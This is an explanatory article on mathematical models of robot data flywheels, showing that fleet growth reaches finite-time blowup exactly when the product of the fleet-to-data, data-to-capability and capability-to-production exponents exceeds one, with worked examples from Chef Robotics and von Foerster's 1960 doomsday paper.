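# When Fleet, Data and Capability Models Blow Up in Finite Time: The Condition on Returns Exponents

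## The loop from fleet to data to capability, and the kinds of growth it can produce

A data flywheel is a feedback loop in which machines collect data as they work, engineers use the data to train better machines, and the better machines are given more work. In robotics, the loop also depends on physically building more robots. Models of the loop specify how strongly a larger fleet increases the flow of data, how strongly data improves the robots' skill, and how strongly skill increases robot production. Depending on those strengths, the modelled fleet grows at an ever lower percentage rate, grows exponentially, or reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call the last case finite-time blowup, or a finite-time singularity. No real fleet can become infinite, but fairly ordinary-looking assumptions are enough to produce this result in the equations.

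Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company whose robot arms portion food into meal trays in factories, says it runs such a loop. According to its post *The Data Flywheel* (2026), each robot records data every time it picks up and places an ingredient, and those data train the models that run the robots. The models can then handle more ingredients and more kinds of tray on the same hardware. Customers see better performance and add robots, which produce more data, "and the flywheel starts turning faster." The company reported a running total of more than 120 million servings in July 2026. Its earlier post, *100 Million Servings and Counting* (2026), gives the same reason for customers adding robots: better results "justified expanding their deployments."

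This account comes from the company selling the product, and some links in it have more evidence than others. The robots do seem useful. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that one customer, Café Spice, doubled or tripled output on each line, and another, Amy's Kitchen, raised labour productivity by 17%. But Chef rents out its robots as a service, and a factory that profits from its first robot has reason to rent a second whether or not the first one's data improved anything. The company's best figure for the link from data to skill comes from a burger-assembly task, where 4.5% more training data, all from the system's own successful runs, raised the success rate from 75% to 91.3%. However, that result is for a model still in development for restaurant kitchens, not for the fleet in the factories.

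The loop also needs something to start it. In Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics startup Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem": robots must do some useful work before they can collect good data on the job, but getting them that far probably takes a lot of data. Chef got around this by starting in food factories, where lines run 16 hours a day and a worker handles only one to four ingredients per shift, so a robot could do useful work while it was still quite limited.

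### Fleet, usable data, capability and returns exponents

The fleet, N, is the number of robots in service. Robots in a warehouse waiting for a customer collect nothing, so they don't count.

Usable data, D, is the accumulated data from the fleet that models can learn from. This is less than everything the robots record, perhaps much less. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that because a robot has to succeed most of the time before anyone will deploy it, it very rarely meets a new situation that matters. An arm that scoops rice ten thousand times without failing records a lot of data, but little of it is useful for training. Chef would presumably reply that its robots also log the position, depth, angle and gripper twist of their failed picks, and use that record to avoid bad picks later. Either way, hours of operation are a poor measure of D.

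Capability, C, is how well the robots do their work, but it has no definite meaning until the modeller states how it is measured. If a robot improves from 99% successful picks to 99.9%, its success rate rises by less than one percent, but its average number of picks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000. A modeller who uses the second measure will therefore find capability far more responsive to data than one who uses the first.

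A returns exponent is the percentage rise in an output when its input rises by one percent; economists call it an elasticity. Doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.4 if the exponent is 0.5, by 2 if it is 1, and by 4 if it is 2. Returns are diminishing when the exponent is below 1 and increasing when it is above 1.

Each link in the loop has its own exponent. As an invented example, suppose the exponents are 0.8 from fleet size to data collection, 0.3 from data to capability, and 2 from capability to robot production. Doubling the fleet then multiplies the data collected per year by about 1.74, doubling the data multiplies capability by about 1.23, and doubling capability multiplies production by 4. Neither the high exponent of 2 nor the low exponent of 0.3 determines by itself how the whole loop behaves.

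### The growth regimes

The simplest way to see what a loop can do is to squeeze it into one equation, in which the growth of the fleet depends only on its present size:

dN/dt = kN^m

Here dN/dt is the number of robots the fleet gains per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and m is the effective exponent, a single number for how strongly the existing fleet drives its own growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) analyses the same equation with the capability of an AI system in place of the number of robots.

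If m is 0, the fleet gains the same number of robots every year, so growth is linear. If m is between 0 and 1, a bigger fleet gains more robots per year, but less than proportionally more, so the percentage growth rate falls as the fleet grows. Growth is then polynomial, and N eventually rises roughly as time to the power 1/(1 − m), or as the square of time when m = 0.5. If m is 1, the yearly gain is proportional to the fleet's size, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

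When m is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the fleet grows. The solution is a power of 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date that depends on k, m and the starting fleet. As t approaches T, N grows without limit, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date.

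Growth blows up in finite time only if the exponent m is above 1, but that threshold is hard to see in practice. In Ord's table, an exponent of 0.999 gives growth like the thousandth power of time, which never blows up, while an exponent of 1.001 gives growth like the thousandth power of 1/(T − t), which blows up at time T. Near the start, either curve would probably look exponential.

The growth regimes differ in whether the fleet's percentage growth rate falls, holds steady or rises. Chef's remark about the flywheel turning faster isn't enough to identify the regime, because for any m above 0 a larger fleet gains more robots per year than a smaller one did. With m = 0.5, for example, the yearly gain keeps increasing for as long as the loop runs, while the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

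All these curves assume unlimited room for growth. The usual way to add a ceiling is to multiply the right-hand side by (1 − N/K), where K is the largest fleet the world can absorb, such as the number of places on assembly lines where a robot arm would be profitable. At m = 1 this gives logistic growth, an S-curve that starts out exponential and levels off at K. The same factor also turns polynomial and hyperbolic growth into S-curves, so even a loop with m = 2 rises steeply and then levels off instead of reaching infinity. Biologists have long used such ceilings, and *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper on world population, cites good logistic fits for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. A ceiling is hard to detect early, because a fleet at 1% of K grows only 1% more slowly than it would without one.

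### Successive doubling times

The regimes are easier to tell apart by how long each doubling of the fleet takes. Each doubling has to add twice as many robots as the one before it, but the fleet, now twice as large, adds them 2^m times as fast. So each doubling takes 2/2^m, or 2^(1 − m), times as long as the previous one. For m = 0.5 this ratio is about 1.41, so the doublings lengthen. It is exactly 1 for m = 1 and one half for m = 2.

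Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots (an invented number) takes two years to double the first time. The table shows how many years the fleet takes to reach each size.

| Fleet size reached | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 8.8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16,000 | 14.5 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024,000 | 150 | 20 | 3.996 |

In the last column, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. There are infinitely many of them, and together they take exactly 4 years. Blowup is a series of shrinking steps like this one, whose total time is finite. Ord takes these numbers from a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If the researchers who double computer speed are themselves AIs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time they need for the next.

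The same arithmetic applies when growth starts much more slowly. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population of two that initially grows at 2% a year, with the growth rate doubling each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years. The total time is finite whenever the ratio of each doubling time to the one before is fixed and below 1, but it can be long. With m = 1.1 and a first doubling of two years, it is about 30 years.

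Von Foerster and his co-authors thought they had found a pattern like the last column in real data. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might raise each member's contribution to growth instead of lowering it. The reasoning behind a data flywheel is similar. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got an effective exponent of almost exactly 2, with a typical error of about 7%. At that exponent, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the blowup. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025.

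Chef's published milestones allow a rough comparison. Its robots had made 1 million servings in 2023, 10 million in early 2024, 50 million in May 2025 and 100 million in April 2026. Going from 1 to 10 million, which is more than three doublings, took little over a year at most, while the single doubling from 50 to 100 million took about eleven months. The doubling time has therefore lengthened, whereas hyperbolic growth would shorten it. This is weak evidence, because servings are not a count of robots and a running total that starts from zero nearly always doubles quickly at first.

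### What a mathematical singularity means

The 1960 fit put the blowup in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The date in the paper's title, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed, and world population is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the formula did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

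Von Foerster and his coauthors don't seem to have expected infinitely many people either. They end their paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek, and that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to rely on a model whose rules never change. This is one person's memory of a conversation, but it fits the paper.

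Ord doubts that anyone who works with such equations believes the quantity will become infinite; they expect the model to stop matching reality before T. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted population and economic data again and got a later date, 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They also noted that population growth had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before that date, so the model can break down long before the singularity it predicts. According to *Financial bubbles*, economists tend to reject any model with a singularity immediately, whereas physicists are used to such models and study what happens near the singularity.

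The robot fleet in the table shows why the model has to fail. With m = 2, the fleet passes a million robots about a day and a half before the blowup, and the equation then requires factories to build the next million in about 17 hours. Motors, floor space or customers would have run short well before that. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulation of automated research "generates a singularity within six years". The sensible reading is similarly that growth in the model keeps speeding up until some limit the model leaves out takes over, and that this happens within six years.

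A hyperbolic model can still be useful. Ord argues that a model may be right over a limited range, as exponential growth is for bacteria that haven't yet filled the dish. Hyperbolic growth involves so many doublings in a short time that the model might hold for only a few years and still describe a rise of several orders of magnitude. That rise would matter much more to a company or a government than the infinity the model predicts afterwards.

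A quantity could reach infinity without contradiction in one case, when capability means the average time between failures. Ord observes that an infinite value would then describe a robot that never fails, and that the same robot's success rate would be 100%. But the number of robots, N, can't be infinite, so a blowup in N always means that the equation has left something out.

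## Writing the loop as equations

The exponent m in dN/dt = kN^m summarises the steps by which existing robots lead to new ones: recording, training, orders and factory work. To find m for a particular fleet, a modeller has to write an equation for each step, and each step has more than one sensible equation. Some of these choices change only a constant, while others change m and therefore how the growth rate depends on the size of the fleet.

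*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models a similar loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Its diagrams show each variable as a point and each influence as an arrow with its own elasticity, and they use a separate symbol wherever a yearly flow adds up to a stock. Each diagram therefore matches exactly one set of equations. A sketch with "data" in a circle would be ambiguous, because "data" could mean this year's recordings or all recordings since the first robot.

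### Robots or robot-hours

N could count robots or the hours they work. If every robot works h hours a year, the fleet supplies hN robot-hours, and h can be absorbed into a constant. Robots that work 16 hours a day collect twice as much data as those that work eight, but doubling either fleet has the same proportional effect. Counting robots is usually simpler because factories add robots to the fleet.

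This no longer holds if h changes as the fleet grows. Suppose the first customers run their robots around the clock and later ones run a single shift, so that each doubling of the fleet cuts the average hours per robot by 13%. Robot-hours then grow only as N^0.8, and a model that counts robots has to include that decline in the exponent a. If robots work longer hours because they have become more capable, capability affects data collection directly, and the model needs a second loop.

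Hours of human work are another separate measure. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, two operators spent four eight-hour days recording 600 demonstrations, or 64 person-hours for 24 hours of recorded movement. Later, four robots under one supervisor produced 600 trajectories in six hours, using six person-hours and 24 robot-hours. The human effort per trajectory fell about tenfold, so a curve of data against person-hours would not reliably show how data grow with the fleet.

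### Data as a stock or as a recent flow

In the simplest version, data accumulate and never expire:

dD/dt = pN^a

where p is a constant. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, use this form with a = 1 in a model of a whole economy, where every unit of output adds a unit of data about the task that produced it. They reason that if data once made a machine better at a fixed task, they always will. That seems right for a robot that scoops the same rice into the same tray, and less so once the customer changes the tray or the manufacturer changes the gripper.

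The alternative is to train only on recent data, say the past year's, and write D = pN^a. The difference is clearest when the fleet stops growing. With recent data only, D and capability stay constant. With an accumulating stock, ten years of recordings from the same robots hold ten times as much data as one year's, which doubles capability at the illustrative b of 0.3.

*Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) compares these two treatments in an economic growth model and finds that long-run growth is similar under both. But this result is for steady exponential growth, where the inflow of data rises by a constant percentage each year and the stock ends up rising by the same percentage, so the choice between them hardly matters. A fleet that grows polynomially has no constant percentage growth rate, and its stock of data outgrows the inflow.

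### Capability as a direct result of data or as a stock

The direct version is C = qD^b, where q is another constant. Farboodi, Koh and Xia use it for the productivity of machines, with an exponent between 0 and 1. They base this on language models, whose test error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. If productivity is one divided by that error, "perhaps raised to some power", it also rises as a power of data. They call this assumption "substantial", and nobody has shown that halving a model's test error doubles what a machine can produce.

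In this version robots improve the moment data arrive and stop improving the moment data stop. A modeller who finds that unrealistic can make capability a stock which research builds up. Ord sets out the standard equation for this, from the economist Charles Jones, in which new technology per year depends on the number of researchers and on the technology that already exists. With data in place of researchers it becomes

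dC/dt = qD^b C^(1 − β)

where β measures how much harder improvements become once engineers have found the easy ones. If the data stopped now, engineers would keep finding improvements in the old recordings, and capability would go on rising roughly as time to the power 1/β.

The b in this equation differs from the b in the direct version. Dividing both sides by C gives the percentage growth rate of capability as qD^b C^(−β). For that rate to hold steady, capability must rise by b/β percent for each one percent rise in data. Cunningham and colleagues use the same relation to estimate the returns to AI research from two growth rates. If β is 0.5, a b of 0.3 in the stock version is equivalent to a b of 0.6 in the direct one, so carrying an exponent from one version to the other without adjusting for β makes the loop product wrong by a factor of two.

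Which version is better depends mostly on timing. If retraining takes weeks and the fleet takes years to double, capability keeps up with the data and the direct version is close enough. Cunningham and colleagues use both versions in one model, where algorithmic efficiency is a stock and capability follows from it immediately.

### Production from capability alone, or from the fleet as well

The last link turns capability into robots:

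dN/dt = rC^c

Here better robots attract more orders and factories fill them, so the size of the existing fleet does not affect the production rate. But a fleet may earn the money for new robots or help to assemble them. The usual way to include this is to multiply the production rate by N^n, where n is the self-production exponent. In the base system, n is zero.

When Farboodi, Koh and Xia hold the number of machines fixed, better data still improve the machines, but automation slows in the long run, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks only as a power of time. When they let people invest part of output in new machines, output reaches infinity at a finite date, even if the returns to data diminish steeply.

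### Why b and c have no meaning apart

Suppose one engineer measures capability as C and another measures it as S = C^s, for some positive s. Leaving out the constants, C = D^b, so S = D^(bs). Production is C^c, which equals S^(c/s) because C = S^(1/s). Changing the measure from C to S therefore changes the exponent b to bs and c to c/s, but their product is still bc.

With the illustrative values b = 0.3 and c = 2, choosing s = 5 gives b = 1.5 and c = 0.4. Returns to data change from diminishing to increasing, though the robots, the recordings and the factory are the same. The loop product doesn't change, since 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 and 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.4 both equal 0.48. So whether robot learning has diminishing returns to data depends partly on the measure, and it doesn't determine what the loop will do.

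Published exponents need the same care. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5, but its size relative to 0.3 depends on how they define capability. They use e raised to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. With e raised to a tenth of the index, the elasticity would be 0.65, and the elasticity of research effort to capability would be ten times as large. As they point out, the product of the two doesn't depend on the definition, but combining the 6.5 with an elasticity from a study that used another scale would give a meaningless number.

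Estimates of b and c should use the same measure of capability. One can also estimate bc directly, without measuring capability, as the percentage rise in robot production when data rise by one percent.

### Changes of measure that are not powers

Many measures of capability are not powers of one another. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) compared its robot-control model with an older one, π0.5, in one-hour runs of a humanoid robot doing logistics work. The new model completed 124 tasks per hour, compared with 19 for π0.5, and ran for 137.4 seconds between human interventions, compared with 46.1. The ratios are 6.5 and 3, and raising the second to a power of about 1.7 gives the first. In simulation, the same two models differed by factors of 4.8 and 1.3 on these measures, which would require a power of about 6.2, so no single s fits both cases.

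Bounded scores cause more trouble. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports training a shared control model on data from fleets of different sizes, with the collection time per robot held fixed. On a phone-packaging task, increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 raised the success rate from 86.7% to 98.3%. The table gives the exponent from fleet size to capability (a and b combined) that this one result implies under different measures of capability. The last two rows use the Elo score from chess, treating the task as the robot's opponent. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other.

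| Measure of capability | 16 robots | 96 robots | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86.7% | 98.3% | 0.07 |
| Attempts per failure | 7.5 | 59 | 1.15 |
| Elo-style score | 326 | 705 | 0.43 |
| Elo-style score plus 1,000 | 1,326 | 1,705 | 0.14 |

The second row is fragile. Both percentages would fit a test of 60 attempts, with 52 successes at first and 59 later. If so, the figure of 59 attempts per failure is based on a single failure, and one more failure would have cut the exponent to about 0.77. The first two rows still differ enough to lead to opposite conclusions about a fleet.

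The success rate gives such a low exponent because it has little room left to rise. Let F be the average number of attempts per failure, so that the success rate is P = 1 − 1/F, and suppose that F grows as D^b. The exponent from data to the success rate is then b(1 − P)/P. With b = 0.3, it is 0.3 when the robots succeed half the time, 0.033 at 90% and 0.003 at 99%. The exponent from the success rate to production rises from 2 at 50% to 198 at 99%, because a 1% increase in the success rate removes a much larger share of the failures when failures are rare. The two exponents multiply to 0.6 when both are taken at the same success rate, so this change of measure also leaves their product unchanged. But each exponent varies with the success rate, so neither can serve as the constant exponent in a power law.

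Elo scores also have an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 to every score changes nothing about the robots, but it cuts the implied exponent from 0.43 to 0.14. Because Elo is logarithmic, it also changes the apparent kind of growth. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which is exponential improvement in strength.

### Which measures agree about a blowup

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. If strength reaches infinity at date T, so does Elo. The choice between them can affect whether growth looks faster than exponential, but not whether it blows up.

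Replacing C with its logarithm can still change the form of the equation. If dC/dt = C² and L = ln C, then dL/dt = (dC/dt)/C = C = e^L. Both quantities blow up at the same time, but the equation for L is not a power law, so L has no single exponent m to compare with 1.

The number of attempts per failure can rise without limit, while the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Ord compares this to a distinction in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, and the infinite time between failures of a robot that never fails is another example.

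The fleet's growth depends on whether orders keep rising with capability, however high capability gets. A factory manager whose robots go from failing once in ten attempts to once in a thousand can do without most of the attendants, but going from one failure in a million to one in ten million probably wouldn't sell any more robots. Ord has a similar doubt about AI research. Time between failures is a duration, not a speed, so sending it to infinity seems unlikely to make each round of the loop much faster.

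The capability in the equations should therefore be a measure for which a given percentage improvement raises purchases by a fairly steady percentage. On a busy production line that is probably tasks per hour, and at a site without staff it may be the time between interventions. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, and broad ones, which affect the wider economy but play no part in that loop. If a fleet becomes very good at packing phones and only phone factories buy more robots, then C in that loop is skill at packing phones rather than the score on a general robotics benchmark.

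### Common errors and their signs

Counting raw hours as usable data usually makes the loop product too high, though not if the usable share stays constant as the fleet grows. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) reports cutting a self-driving dataset by up to 40% without making the trained driving system worse. If the same 40% were redundant at every fleet size, only the constant p would change. But if larger fleets record proportionally more repetition, counting raw hours overstates the exponent a. Raw hours might grow in proportion to the fleet, giving an apparent a of 1, while usable data grow as N^0.8. Studies of b often start from selected data. The 447,000 driving hours behind *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), for example, had already been filtered and deduplicated. Combining an a from raw hours with a b from selected hours would raise the illustrative product from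 0.48 to 0.6.

The error can also go in the opposite direction, because people get better at collecting data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes six operators who went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks, so an hour late in that period produced far more demonstrations than an hour at the start. Successful demonstrations could still be poor, since models trained on recordings with needless detours kept about 90% of the extra distance. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues argue in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) that a failed attempt, on the other hand, can be excellent data if the recording shows what went wrong.

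Fitting a power law to a bounded score can make the product too high or too low. A fit from the middle of the range overshoots. Starting from 50% success with an exponent of 0.3, for example, a hundred times more data would give a success rate of 199%. A fit near the top gives an exponent close to zero, like the 0.07 in the table, which makes the product much too low if c comes from an unbounded measure such as attempts per failure.

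Another error is to count one effect in two exponents. The exponents in the table already measure how capability responds to fleet size, so they include a. Using one of them as b and multiplying by a again would apply the diminishing returns to fleet size twice, lowering the illustrative product from 0.48 to 0.384. Counting a boost twice would instead make the loop too strong. Suppose a company's sales rose partly because its robots improved and partly because a larger fleet earned more money to build with. A modeller who credits the whole rise to capability when estimating c, and then adds a self-production exponent n for the money, would make this mistake.

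### The base system

With accumulating data, capability that follows directly from data, and production that depends on capability alone, the loop is

dD/dt = pN^a

C = qD^b

dN/dt = rC^c

The constants p, q and r set the units and the pace. The example exponents are still a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 2.

To find how such a fleet grows in the long run, suppose N rises as t^x. Data then arrive as t^(0.8x) and accumulate to t^(0.8x + 1). Production goes as D^(bc), or D^0.6, which is t^(0.48x + 0.6). It must also match the fleet's growth rate, which goes as t^(x − 1). Equating the two exponents gives x = 1.6/0.52, or about 3.1. If only recent data count, the extra 1 from accumulation drops out, and x = 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Once the starting conditions stop mattering, a tenfold increase in elapsed time multiplies the fleet by about 1,200 in the first case and 84 in the second. Growth is polynomial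 in both cases because the loop product is still 0.48.

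## Testing whether the product of the exponents exceeds one

The estimate that the base fleet grows as about t^3.1 rested on the assumption that it grows as some power of time. That method finds the right power if there is one, but it can't rule out a different kind of growth. Solving the equations directly needs no such assumption, and it shows that the kind of growth changes when the loop product, abc, passes one.

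### Deriving the effective exponent

Putting C = qD^b into the equation for robot production leaves two changing quantities, the fleet and its data. With suitable units for both (and for time, if abc is exactly 1), the constants p, q and r disappear, and the loop becomes

dN/dt = D^(bc)

dD/dt = N^a

The difficulty is that the growth of each quantity depends on the other. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time:

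dN/dD = D^(bc) / N^a

This is the number of robots the fleet gains for each unit of data it gains. Rearranging gives N^a dN = D^(bc) dD, with the fleet on one side and the data on the other, and integrating both sides gives

N^(1 + a)/(1 + a) − D^(1 + bc)/(1 + bc) = E

The first term depends only on the fleet and the second only on the data. Both terms keep growing, but their difference, E, is conserved, meaning it keeps its first-day value. Fujiwara, Ikeda and Wakasugi (2017), in *Blow-up of solutions for weakly coupled systems of complex Ginzburg-Landau equations*, use this conserved quantity to reduce a pair of equations to one, following earlier work by Mochizuki.

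The conserved quantity gives D for any value of N. Substituting that into the production equation leaves the fleet alone:

dN/dt = [(1 + bc)(N^(1 + a)/(1 + a) − E)]^(bc/(1 + bc))

As the fleet grows, N^(1 + a) becomes so large that E hardly matters. Dropping E gives dN/dt = kN^m, with k a constant and

m = bc(1 + a)/(1 + bc)

Subtracting 1 from both sides shows where the threshold lies:

m − 1 = (abc − 1)/(1 + bc)

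Since 1 + bc is always positive, m exceeds one exactly when abc does. The same steps for the data give an effective exponent of a(1 + bc)/(1 + a), which differs from m but also exceeds one exactly when abc does.

As before, the fleet reaches infinity in finite time only if m is above 1. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies the same rule to an AI system that designs its own improvements.

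### What the starting constant changes

The exponent m describes the fleet only once E has become negligible, and growth before then can be misleading. Suppose a company with the illustrative exponents (a = 0.8, b = 0.3, c = 2) puts a fleet to work with no data. In the model, production starts from zero and picks up as data come in, so the fleet's percentage growth rate rises until the fleet is about 1.9 times its original size, and then falls for good. Anyone who saw only the rise would think the loop was heading for a blowup, although the product of its exponents is just 0.48.

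A falling growth rate can also be mistaken for a sign that the loop will not blow up. Suppose c is 5, so that the product is 1.2 and the loop does blow up. Suppose also that the company starts with a large archive from years of pilot projects, about six times as much data as a fleet of its size would have on the long-run path. New robots then add little to the archive, so production stays almost constant and the percentage growth rate falls. It begins to rise only after the fleet has grown about 52-fold.

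In the first example, E quickly becomes negligible. By the time the fleet has grown tenfold, N^1.8 has grown by a factor of 63 and production is within 1% of kN^m. The archive in the second example takes much longer to become negligible.

Song (2020), in *Quenching, global existence and blowup phenomena in heat transfer*, proves that the starting amounts of robots and data do not affect whether the fleet reaches infinity in finite time. The proof compares the fleet and data terms in the conserved quantity. If their ratio starts between some number below one and some number above one, it stays between them. The growth of the fleet therefore always lies between two fixed multiples of N^m. If m is above 1, a fleet growing at even the lower of these rates reaches infinity in finite time, and if m is 1 or less, a fleet growing at even the higher rate never does. The proof assumes some robots and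 some data at the start, but a fleet that starts with no data has some a moment later.

### Growth below, at and above one

When the product is below one, the fleet eventually grows as a power of time:

N grows as t^((1 + bc)/(1 − abc))

The data grow as t^((1 + a)/(1 − abc)). With the illustrative values, the power is about 3.1 for the fleet, as before, and 1.8/0.52, or about 3.5, for the data. The effective exponent for the fleet is 0.675, so each doubling of the fleet takes 25% longer than the last.

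In this case the equations also have a solution in which the fleet and the data follow these powers exactly, starting from no robots and no data at time zero. A fleet that stays at zero solves the same equations. Growth can start from zero here because N^0.8 and D^0.6 have infinite slope there, but this solution has no practical meaning, since a real fleet has at least one robot.

When the product is exactly one, both quantities grow exponentially, at different rates. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, c must be about 4.17. If the fleet then grows by 10% a year, data grow by about 8%, capability by about 2.4%, and production by about 10%, which is just enough to keep the fleet growing at 10%.

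When the product is exactly one, even a small effect that the power laws leave out can change the outcome. Kendiukhov gives the example of growth proportional to A ln A, where A is the level of AI. The logarithm is a very weak boost, but it makes A grow as e raised to an exponential, which outgrows any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm were squared, A would reach infinity in finite time. A modeller who estimates a product of exactly one therefore can't conclude much about the distant future.

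Above one, the fleet blows up at a date T:

N grows as (T − t)^(−(1 + bc)/(abc − 1))

For the data, the power is −(1 + a)/(abc − 1). *Single-point blow-up for a semilinear parabolic system* (Souplet, 2009) calls the absolute values of these two powers the "standard scaling exponents" of the pair. With c = 5, m is 1.08 and the powers are −12.5 for the fleet and −9 for the data. Each time the time left before blow-up halves, the fleet grows about 5,800-fold and the data 512-fold, but capability only about 6.5-fold.

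All three quantities reach infinity on the same date. The difference between the fleet and data terms, E, is constant, so the fleet cannot become infinite while the data stays finite. Song notes that in other coupled systems one quantity can blow up while the other stays finite.

The power of the remaining time is largest in magnitude when the product of the exponents is just above one, as in Ord's example of m = 1.001, so a large power doesn't mean a strong loop. With c = 10 and a product of 2.4, the fleet's power is only about −2.9, which means the fleet grows roughly sevenfold each time the remaining time halves.

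In the next table, c varies while a stays at 0.8 and b at 0.3. Each fleet starts with 1,000 robots, is already on its long-run path, and doubles over the next two years.

| c | Loop product | m | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to 1,024,000 robots | Years to blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.675 | 25% longer | 67 | never |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.982 | 1.3% longer | 21 | never |
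| 4.17 | 1 | 1 | the same | 20 | never |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 5.4% shorter | 16 | 37 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.35 | 22% shorter | 8.5 | 9.3 |

Raising c from 4 to 5 takes the loop across the threshold but shortens the thousandfold increase only from 21 years to 16. Whether the loop blows up makes a large difference only later, at fleet sizes the world may have no room for. Raising c from 2 to 4 leaves the loop below the threshold but saves 46 years, so it matters much more to anyone planning factories than crossing the threshold does.

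The effective exponent m also stays below 1 + a, or 1.8 here, however large c becomes, because even a factory that responds very strongly to better robots must wait for data to accumulate. This fleet therefore could not reach the exponent of almost 2 that von Foerster and his coauthors fitted to world population.

### Data as a flow and capability as a stock

The previous section left open whether old recordings stay useful and whether capability follows data immediately. Neither choice moves the threshold.

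If only recent data count, then D = N^a. Substituting this into the production equation gives dN/dt = N^(abc), so the effective exponent is the product of the three exponents.

If capability is a stock that research builds up, the loop has three growth equations. In the simplest version, where improvements don't get harder to find, they are

dD/dt = N^a

dC/dt = D^b

dN/dt = C^c

Dividing one equation by another no longer helps. Fujiwara, Ikeda and Wakasugi (2017), in *Lifespan of solutions for a weakly coupled system of semilinear heat equations*, point out that loops of three or more quantities have no conserved identity like the one for two. Matching powers still works, however. Suppose that near the blowup date N, D and C grow as (T − t) to the powers −x, −y and −z. Taking a growth rate adds one to the size of each power, so the three equations require

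y + 1 = ax

z + 1 = by

x + 1 = cz

Solving the equations gives x = (1 + c + bc)/(abc − 1). A blowup requires x to be positive, which is true only if abc exceeds one. Fujiwara and his coauthors give the formula for any number of stocks in a ring, and its denominator is always one less than the product of all the exponents.

The theorem assumes that every exponent is at least 1, which excludes a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, but a comparison argument covers smaller exponents. In this loop, more of any quantity makes the next one grow faster, so a fleet that starts ahead of another in robots, data and capability stays ahead in all three. Kamke proved a general version of this principle. When the product is above one, there is an exact solution that blows up at date T, and its starting values can be made as small as needed by choosing a later T. Any real fleet with positive starting values is therefore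 ahead of some such solution and blows up by that solution's date T. When the product is below one, the exact solution grows as a power of time. If it starts far enough along its path, it stays ahead of the real fleet, so the fleet stays finite. When the product equals one, a large enough exponential stays ahead of the fleet, which again stays finite.

The pace does depend on the version. The table below gives the long-run growth for a product of 0.48 (c = 2), and the time to blowup for a product of 1.2 (c = 5) if the next doubling takes two years.

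| Version of the loop | m at 0.48 | Fleet grows as | m at 1.2 | Years to blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recent data count | 0.48 | t^1.9 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Data accumulate (base system) | 0.675 | t^3.1 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Data and capability both accumulate | 0.856 | t^6.9 | 1.027 | 109 |

Each additional stock pulls m towards 1, whether m starts below or above it. In a slowing loop, a stock keeps rising even when the yearly inflow has almost stopped growing, and this keeps production up. In an accelerating loop, much of the stock dates from years when the fleet was smaller, so it lags behind the inflow. A modeller who wrongly lets data accumulate will make a weak loop look faster than it is and a strong one look slower, but will still put each on the correct side of the threshold.

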